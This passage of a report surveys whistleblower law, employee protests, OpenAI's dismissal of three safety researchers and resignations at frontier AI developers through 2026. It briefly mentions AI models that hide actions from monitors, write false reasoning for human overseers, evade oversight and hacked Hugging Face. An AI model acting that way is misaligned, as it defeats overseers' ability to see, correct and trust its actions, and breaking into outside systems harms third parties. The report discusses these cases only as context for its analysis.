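New York's general law is broader than SB 53 in several respects. According to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*, it protects employees even if they don't work on safety or foresee 50 casualties. It also protects people who refuse to take part in a dangerous activity.

In New York, an employee who wants to go to a public body must normally tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, or where the employee reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence. New York also holds the employer to a less demanding standard of proof than California does, which favors employees less. A court can make an employee pay the employer's legal fees if the claim had no basis in law or fact.

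The state's new AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed the bill's whistleblower protections before it passed. The removal matters less than it seems because the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, imposes duties much like SB 53's, and section 740 already protects people who report violations of state law.

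#### Europe

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. An employee may go straight to a public authority. The directive also protects some public disclosures, which neither California nor New York does explicitly. Someone who goes public is protected only if they had already reported the problem and received no appropriate response in time, or if they reasonably believe either that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or let evidence disappear.

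The directive still concerns illegality, so it may not cover a danger that the AI Act permits. It is also unclear how much it could help a researcher in San Francisco. Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law, which covers dangers to health and safety as well as illegal acts.

#### Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, and would stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. Employees who won could get their jobs back with double back pay. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical rules that would also cover contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

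None of these proposals was law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in late August. The following month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The defence bill is a more promising route because Congress passes one every year, but lawmakers can easily drop a proposed amendment before the final vote.

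### What company policies add

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. The January 2026 version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers contractors as well as employees. It defines a safety concern as any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, with no minimum number of victims. Staff can raise a concern with colleagues, with the Compliance team, or anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI opened that line in April 2024, when departing staff could still lose equity under its exit agreements.

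OpenAI's policy gives staff no guaranteed access to the board. Compliance reviews a safety concern with experts and may send it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. Compliance may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. For reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The main text of the policy sets no comparable deadline for safety concerns.

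SB 53 partly fills this gap. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel, give anyone who files a report monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a complaint with directors named in it. LawAI notes two weaknesses. Companies may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, especially if few people can use the channel. Employees may use the channel if they act in good faith, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause, so someone with an honest hunch could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53.

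OpenAI allows staff to report to outside authorities, including regulators and Congress, without telling the company first. It makes no similar promise about disclosures to journalists, independent researchers or the public, and it lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct. OpenAI has largely met the first of the four requests made in 2024. It has only partly met the second, because its anonymous channel runs through its own Compliance team, and it has not granted the fourth.

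Other developers are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), based on a company survey, lists OpenAI's policy as public in November 2025, while Anthropic's and xAI's apparently were not. Anthropic had described part of its system in its 2024 scaling policy. Staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and could take complaints about the officer himself to the board. This let staff bypass a powerful executive, but the system covered only breaches of the scaling policy, a much narrower range of issues than OpenAI defines as safety concerns.

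Listed companies, such as Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic, must give staff a confidential way to complain about accounting to the board's audit committee, but no equivalent rule covers complaints about a dangerous model.

Policies also carry less force than laws. AIWI warns that they rarely create rights an employee can enforce in court, because American technology companies usually reserve the power to dismiss staff at will. It also suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research which found that people who had done so made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure alone doesn't establish this, because most employees probably complain internally first, and so would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were relatively safe.

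### A missing test result

Suppose a researcher in California works for a large developer. Her team finds that a new model can sometimes hide its actions from the company's monitors. The system card describes other tests but not the one that showed this, and she suspects that managers removed it to avoid delaying the launch.

SB 53 requires the company to summarise the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and a system card can serve as that summary. If the test was part of such an assessment, the omission may be illegal. It may also make the company's other statements misleading. The company could answer that a summary need not include every result, that it had a valid security reason for withholding this one, or that it acted reasonably and in good faith. To be protected, the researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, but she doesn't have to prove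 that it did.

Her protection then depends heavily on whom she tells:

| Recipient | Does California law protect her? |
|---|---|
| Her manager, or a colleague with authority to correct the card | Yes |
| The company's anonymous channel | Very probably, though the company might identify her |
| The California attorney general | Yes |
| A colleague with no authority over the matter | Not clearly |
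| A trustee of Anthropic, or a director of the OpenAI Foundation | Not clearly, because they may not count as having authority over her |
| An outside safety researcher | No explicit protection |
| A journalist or the public | No explicit protection |

The uncertainty about trustees and Foundation directors is awkward because their job is to hold the companies to their missions. A developer could remove this uncertainty by promising in a contract not to punish anyone who speaks to them.

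If the company is publicly traded, the researcher may also have protection under a federal law that covers employees who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. She would need to reasonably believe that the omission misled investors. That belief is more plausible if the company had told investors that its monitoring was reliable.

Suppose instead that the missing result showed the model giving poor medical advice in some languages. That probably isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the company had no duty under that law to publish it. In California the researcher would have to identify another law that the company broke, such as a ban on deceiving consumers. In New York she could report the danger itself if she reasonably believed it was substantial and specific, normally after telling a supervisor. New York's law could still cover her if she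 were a contractor, but SB 53 would not.

The researcher would take less risk by telling the attorney general which test is missing and where the company stores the result than by copying the files. OpenAI's policy treats taking documents out of its computer systems as theft unless the law protects it, and the company dismissed three researchers in October 2026 for what it called mishandling sensitive information. If she also sent the files to a reporter and then lost her job, the company could argue that it would have dismissed her for the leak even without the protected report.

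## What happens when employees object from inside?

Employees sometimes change what a frontier AI developer does, but outsiders can rarely show that staff pressure was the cause. The clearest case of employee influence is Google's decision in 2018 to give up a Pentagon project. Google has since taken on more military work despite its employees' objections. When OpenAI has moved towards its internal critics' positions, it has usually had other reasons as well. Many employees criticise their companies in public and keep their jobs. But in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had publicly criticised it, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

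| Date | What staff did | What they wanted | Did a decision change? | Did staff cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Google staff signed a petition and some resigned | An end to a Pentagon drone project | Yes | Very probably |
| April 2024 | Google staff occupied offices | An end to a cloud contract with Israel's government | No | – |
| February 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff signed a joint letter | No AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing | OpenAI revised its Pentagon contract | Perhaps in part |
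| April 2026 | Google staff signed a letter | No classified military work | No | – |
| July 2026 | Staff of several developers signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Government help to build ways of slowing AI | No clear change | – |
| September 2026 | OpenAI researchers had criticised a political group | An end to support for it | Greg Brockman dropped a $25 million donation | Plausibly |

### Criticism from serving staff

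Most arguments inside a company stay there, so outsiders mainly see what employees post online. Top researchers have unusual freedom to post. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the developers' loose policies let these researchers boast about results, attack rivals and discuss the AI race on X.

Some employees used that freedom in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Mikita Balesni, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, as The Straits Times reported. OpenAI dismissed both men about three weeks later.

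An employee who posts an alarming statement may be agreeing with the company's leadership rather than dissenting. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that month that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. He was quoting an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, who agreed with him.

### Protests at Google over military work

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone project, and about a dozen resigned. Google's managers first defended the contract publicly, then announced that they would not renew it. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, reportedly told staff that one reason was that the backlash had been terrible for the company. This is strong evidence that the protest worked.

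Later protests went worse for the staff. In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count. Google said the dismissed employees had disrupted its offices, while the organisers said some had not taken part in the protests.

In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on classified networks, which are cut off from the internet. They said the only safeguard would be trust in the customer. The number of employees who signed the request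 passed 600, but Google signed the agreement with the Pentagon that same week.

Some staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters then tried to organise. Fortune (2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there backed a bid for recognition, and that they wanted to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. Gizmodo adds that workers wrote to management in early May to ask for recognition of that union and a second one, Unite. Compulsory recognition in Britain gives a union the right to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, not over Google's choice of customers, although a recognised union could organise protests more easily.

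Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, concludes that staff now have limited leverage. Several things had changed since 2018:

- **Support was narrower.** The 2018 petition had signatures from nearly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company. The 2026 letter had about 0.3%, because the company had more than doubled in size and fewer people signed.
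- **Google had removed its ban on weapons work in 2025.** Staff could no longer argue that management was breaking its own written rule.
- **Competitors had signed similar contracts.** OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all had deals with the Pentagon, so an employee who left Google in protest had fewer places to go.
- **Refusing had become riskier.** The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for insisting on limits.

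### Letters during the Pentagon dispute

Two months earlier, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, staff at OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands and to defend the same two limits as Anthropic. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on, and the total later reached nearly 900.

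OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, the day after the letter appeared. Altman told employees that the government was willing to write OpenAI's limits into the contract, according to Fortune (2026). Within days the company was renegotiating to add an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans. In a memo quoted by Fortune (2026), Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

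The letter may have contributed to this revision, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures. Altman had already told staff that he wanted the same limits as Anthropic. In his memo, he was also concerned with how the deal looked, which mattered to customers and the public as well as to employees. Staff can more plausibly claim that they made a vague contract harder for him to defend.

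Some Google and OpenAI employees went further and filed a court brief in support of Anthropic, signing in a personal capacity, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy (Fortune, 2026). Despite the letter, Google's management signed its classified deal in April.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest staff letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

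The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), and the total soon passed 1,200. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories were anonymous. Some may have feared their employers, but others may have wanted to avoid online abuse or attention from immigration officials.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a rough estimate of how much of each workforce signed, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn:

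| Employer | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares do not measure agreement, because many employees may have supported the letter without signing it or may never have seen it. Senior people were more likely to sign, and those who did included Dario Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

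The letter is a poor example of dissent because its signatories directed their request to the government and asked nothing of their employers, which made it easy for those employers to support. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was still informative because it showed that many people at competing companies agreed that no company could safely slow down alone.

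Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the letter's mild wording disguised the danger of human extinction. Mowshowitz answered that the vagueness was deliberate and had attracted people who disagreed about the size of the risk. Both have a point, since the broad wording drew an impressive number of signatures but left it unclear what the signatories would support if the time came to slow down.

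The government has shown little enthusiasm. President Trump later called demands for a slowdown a "hoax" (The New Voice of Ukraine, *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, 2026). The letter had a clearer effect on the language of the debate. OpenAI's Jasmine Wang had coined "pacing" as an alternative to "pausing", and within two months Amodei used it in the title of an essay proposing a slowdown.

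### Did researchers change OpenAI's politics?

OpenAI researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped to push the company's lobbying from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a very late stage, a California bill on independent audits. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

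OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that technology was advancing.

The timing fits both accounts, since the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI new evidence about its models in July and the researchers' public criticism grew over the same summer. Researchers benefit from seeming influential and a company benefits from seeming to follow the evidence, so their motives don't settle which account is right. A source close to the Trump administration also credited the researchers, complaining that they had "neutered" OpenAI. This is slightly better evidence because the source disliked the result, although a source frustrated with OpenAI might just have wanted someone to blame.

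Brockman's decision fits the researchers' account better than the company's. OpenAI's statement concerned its policy positions, not its president's political donations, and researchers had singled out the group that would have received the money. But Curi reports no explanation from Brockman, who had another possible reason to withdraw, since the midterm elections were about five weeks away and the public had become more hostile to AI.

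People close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation, which is that executives now expect some regulation and want to shape it. That would account for OpenAI's new positions even if its researchers had said nothing. Staff most likely affected the timing and some details of a change that OpenAI had several reasons to make. The explanations also overlap, because executives learn much of what they know about the technology from these researchers. Internal records of OpenAI's position on the California bill before and after staff objected would be better evidence than either side's public statements.

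### Who has leverage?

Employees have leverage when they can easily leave and the company would lose a lot if they did. The best AI researchers meet both conditions. Few people can do their work, and competition for them in 2025 pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Many also have favourable terms for receiving their shares, so leaving costs them less. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

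Most other employees are easier to replace. A recruiter, a salesperson or a typical software engineer may care just as much about a military contract, but losing one of them would not delay a model. Contractors can lose their work without any formal dismissal. Foreign staff on the most common American visa for skilled workers usually have 60 days to find a new employer after losing a job, which makes confronting management riskier for them.

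Employees can gain leverage by acting together. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the board reinstated him. But employees who oppose management, rather than support it, are unlikely to be so united. Anthropic expects models to take over more of the research, which may also reduce researchers' leverage.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

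On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had parted with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal named them as Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

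Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and had examined the breach at OpenAI's invitation. Wang, a program manager, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. All three had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Wang had written that it was "hard to overstate how dangerous" it was to speed towards recursive self-improvement.

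The three replied on 8 October in posts on X and in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answered the accusations they had heard:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI had told him, without details or anything in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies while the investigation was under way.
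- **Balesni** said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets. He had been working with other developers on commitments to keep models monitorable, and said that he had removed sensitive details from documents and had coordinated with board members and senior executives.
- **Wang** said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

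They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to specify how staff may work with outside organisations. They warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. METR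 declined to comment on the dismissals.

OpenAI did not publish the details of any violation, and it described METR's part inconsistently. The Straits Times reported on 2 October that the alleged violations included work involving an outside evaluator. A week later, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. The company may have been protecting the privacy of its former employees or of METR, but the inconsistency makes its account harder to assess.

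### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner of its Superalignment team, in similar circumstances in April 2024. The Information reported that the company had accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, which angered management, and he received a formal warning. He said OpenAI later told him that the memo was a major reason for firing him rather than warning him again. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had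 removed the sensitive parts and that sharing such documents was normal at the company.

OpenAI replied that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. Neither side published the document or the investigation records. If his account is accurate, OpenAI treated a report to its own board as an offence, which would be much more worrying than strict rules about outsiders.

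### Retaliation or security enforcement?

A company with valuable and dangerous secrets needs to punish people who leak them, and safety researchers should not be exempt. The same rule can also give managers an excuse to remove a critic. Both can be true of one case, if an employee broke a rule that managers normally ignore and they enforced it because of the criticism. The following facts would help to distinguish the explanations:

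| What to check | What would suggest retaliation | What is public about October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | It was unclear, or the company wrote it afterwards | OpenAI calls its policies clear; the researchers say some were still being written |
| Similar conduct | Other staff did the same and kept their jobs | Nothing |
| Timing | The investigation began after the criticism | The dismissals came about three weeks after the posts; the start of the investigation is unknown |
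| Procedure | The staff had no chance to answer the evidence | The researchers say that some allegations never reached them |
| The reason given | It changed, or records do not support it | OpenAI has alleged repeated violations but published no evidence |

How OpenAI treated similar conduct by others is probably the most useful of these. Wang said in the joint letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and many other outspoken critics have kept their jobs. This makes it unlikely that OpenAI dismisses anyone who talks about the dangers of AI. But the three researchers' main complaint is that OpenAI punished them for working closely with outside safety groups, which most of the signatories did not do. A fair comparison would need to include other staff who shared information with outsiders, including those who did so for commercial reasons.

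The Safety and Security Committee could compare the cases without revealing secrets by reading the investigation files, interviewing both sides and publishing a short finding on whether OpenAI had applied its rules evenly. The dismissals may discourage staff even if they were justified, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which contacts are safe.

### What staff told Axios in November 2026

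On 24 November Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for human monitors.

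The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but very few compared with the roughly 16,000 people who work at the two companies, and some of the sources may have worked elsewhere. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so readers cannot tell from the article how many of their colleagues agree. Unnamed sources also risk little by exaggerating, although staff who could be fired for talking have a good reason to stay anonymous.

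The technical claims are more credible than the estimate of staff opinion because the companies have themselves reported models that could evade monitors or conceal their objectives.

Neither company denied the report in the responses that Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Its spokesperson said it had already delayed pretraining a model to improve security, apparently the delay that Amodei announced six days later. The article therefore did not cause that decision. Employees' earlier internal warnings may have contributed, but Anthropic has not said whether they did.

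## What do resignations show?

Most people who publicly resign from a frontier AI developer offer a forecast or a moral judgement, and only a few report a fact about the company that outsiders could check. The most specific complaints come from people who left OpenAI in 2024. Those who left Anthropic in 2026 tended to praise their colleagues' motives and object to the race to develop AI. Far more employees leave each year without publicly saying why, and some people join these companies because of the same fears that lead others to quit.

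| Who left | Company and date | Job | Main claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Led or did research | Value: how to build AI responsibly | Founded Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Senior researcher | Forecast: AI could escape human control | Public speaking |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Forecast: OpenAI would not act responsibly near AGI | Founded the AI Futures Project |
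| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-led the Superalignment team | Fact: his team lacked computing power | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Senior adviser on AGI readiness | Fact: limits on what he could publish | Founded a nonprofit that promotes AI audits |
| Igor Babuschkin | xAI, August 2025 | Co-founder | No complaint | Founded an investment firm |
| Yann LeCun | Meta, late 2025 | Chief AI scientist | Fact and forecast: misleading test results, the wrong research | Founded AMI Labs |
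| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher | Forecast: advertising would lead to manipulation | Held a fellowship at Harvard |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Led safeguards research | Value: pressure to set principles aside | Planned to study poetry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Safety researcher | Forecast: the race may end in catastrophe | METR |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, about August 2026 | Led a research infrastructure team | Value: Anthropic may do more harm than good | Talks with people across the industry |
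| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | Forecast: the race may kill everyone | Left the industry |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | Led the writing of safety reports | Judgement: OpenAI's culture is "broken" | Not known |

### The split that created Anthropic

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he resigned in December 2020, and several colleagues soon followed. OpenAI announced the departures in friendly terms, saying the group planned a project with less product development and more research. Amodei has since denied that the group left over the Microsoft deal. He said its members believed that larger models needed safety work alongside scaling, and that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive.

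Few people knew more about OpenAI's research than Amodei, but his disagreement was about values and trust, which outsiders can't verify. The split has also become part of Anthropic's marketing. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that the company has presented itself as the more responsible developer ever since.

Paul Christiano left OpenAI in the same period because he wanted to do more theoretical alignment research and thought OpenAI wasn't the best place for it, according to Fortune (2023). He also put the chance of an AI takeover that kills most people at 10% to 20%. Someone who knew only about his forecast and his departure might have assumed that he left because of the forecast.

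### OpenAI's leavers in 2024

Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it builds AGI. His costly refusal to sign the company's exit agreement is good evidence that he meant it. But it can't show that his forecast was right, and as a governance researcher he would not have seen everything executives were planning.

Leike's complaint about computing power was much easier to check. Altman did not dispute it and agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, but unnamed sources had supported his account in Fortune.

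Brundage advised OpenAI on how prepared it was for AGI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other developer was ready, and that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. His milder complaint about the company itself was that its restrictions on what staff could publish had become too tight, though he accepted that an employer may impose some. OpenAI said it supported his move to independent research.

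John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, joined Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment. He said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in the field. Leike had left less than three months earlier saying nearly the opposite. Schulman did not run the Superalignment team, so he had less direct knowledge than Leike of its requests for computing power, but his statement is a reason not to count every safety researcher's departure as a protest.

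### Google, Meta and xAI

Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He said the company had acted very responsibly. His resignation was therefore evidence that he feared the technology and that senior employees may feel limited in what they can say publicly, but it was not evidence of misconduct.

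LeCun left Meta for different reasons. He thinks fears of human extinction are exaggerated and that language models, the technology behind chatbots, will never lead to superintelligence. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist but did not run its Llama project, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that staff had massaged the test results of the Llama 4 models by using different versions for different tests. Meta had earlier denied a separate allegation that it had trained the models on test questions.

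At xAI, six of the twelve founders had left by mid-February 2026. None is known to have publicly accused the company of neglecting safety. One of them, Babuschkin, said his new firm would support AI safety research, and another cited illness. Musk attributed some of the later departures to a reorganisation. The Verge quoted former xAI employees who described safety work there as dead. They were anonymous, but their claim was at least plausible, because users had created sexualised images of children with Grok only weeks before.

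### Early 2026

Sharma and Hitzig resigned from rival companies on 9 February 2026. Business Today (2026) reports that Sharma warned in his letter that humanity's wisdom had to grow along with its power. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how hard it was to let values govern actions. Anthropic thanked him and told CNN that he had not been its overall head of safety, although some headlines implied that he had.

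Sharma led research on safeguards, so he would have seen many of the compromises his letter alludes to, but he did not describe any of them. Fifteen days later Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The timing suggests a link, but nobody can establish one because he did not name a specific decision.

In The New York Times, Hitzig objected more specifically to OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and she feared that a company dependent on advertising would eventually exploit those disclosures. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would be labelled and would not affect answers. Hitzig expected it to keep that promise at first, but she worried about what would happen once the revenue mattered.

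### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI. He resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 with a series of posts on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused OpenAI's staff of not taking the stakes seriously enough. He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were racing to get there first because they thought no competitor would be as careful.

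Coxon had worked on pretraining at Anthropic for only four months, so he could see how fast models were improving but had little time to learn how the company made decisions. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually force it to skip steps in overseeing its models. Queally (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which he called Anthropic's safety efforts earnest.

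Some people suspected that Coxon's resignation was a marketing stunt, since a product that sounds frightening may also sound valuable. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had no Anthropic shares to promote. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company too.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%. He adds in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that studies how to oversee models, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were generally the most worried. The Washington Times (2026) quotes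 him saying that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down".

Hubinger and Marks endorsed Coxon's account of the danger, but not his conclusion that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, which Hubinger came close to denying. The most valuable part of their posts is Hubinger's admission about the missing plan, because he leads the research and could be expected to know if one existed. His 10% is a personal estimate, but not an unusual one in the field. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction, or something similarly bad, from losing control of advanced AI.

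Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Huamani reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*).

### Benton, Robinson and Zarkesh

Coxon's resignation prompted Benton to explain why he had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition leads every developer to underinvest in safety. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. His main complaint is that a developer could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and he went to METR to work on independent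 checks.

Robinson had quit OpenAI by early October, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). His job required him to gather evidence from the people who tested the models, so he could have known whether the published reports left out anything important. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did from a description of the culture as "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

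Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to train models to use computers. He published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) on his own website on 26 November and updated it on 1 December, when newspapers noticed it. He says he left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He credits the company for its alignment research, its work with legislators, and its recent decisions to admit outside evaluators and delay a training run.

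Zarkesh's criticisms include one decision that outsiders can examine. Anthropic planned to end zero data retention, under which it does not store what business customers send to its models, but then reversed course. Zarkesh regards this as a safety policy that gave way to competition, presumably because a company can investigate misuse more easily if it keeps records. Customers also have legitimate reasons to want their data deleted, so the reversal alone is weak evidence that Anthropic neglects safety.

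### What the leavers have in common

Leike's complaint that safety teams lacked resources is the best supported of all. The people who left Anthropic in 2026 didn't say that its safety teams lacked money or computing power. Benton argues that the whole industry spends too little compared with the danger. That claim is harder to test because it depends on how large the danger is.

At OpenAI, the charge that **leaders weren't candid** comes mainly from the former directors, and from staff who learned what their exit agreements said. Coxon made a weaker charge, writing that many executives and senior researchers sound calm in the press but admit their fear in private. This doesn't fit Amodei very well, since his public estimate of the danger is high, but it may fit others.

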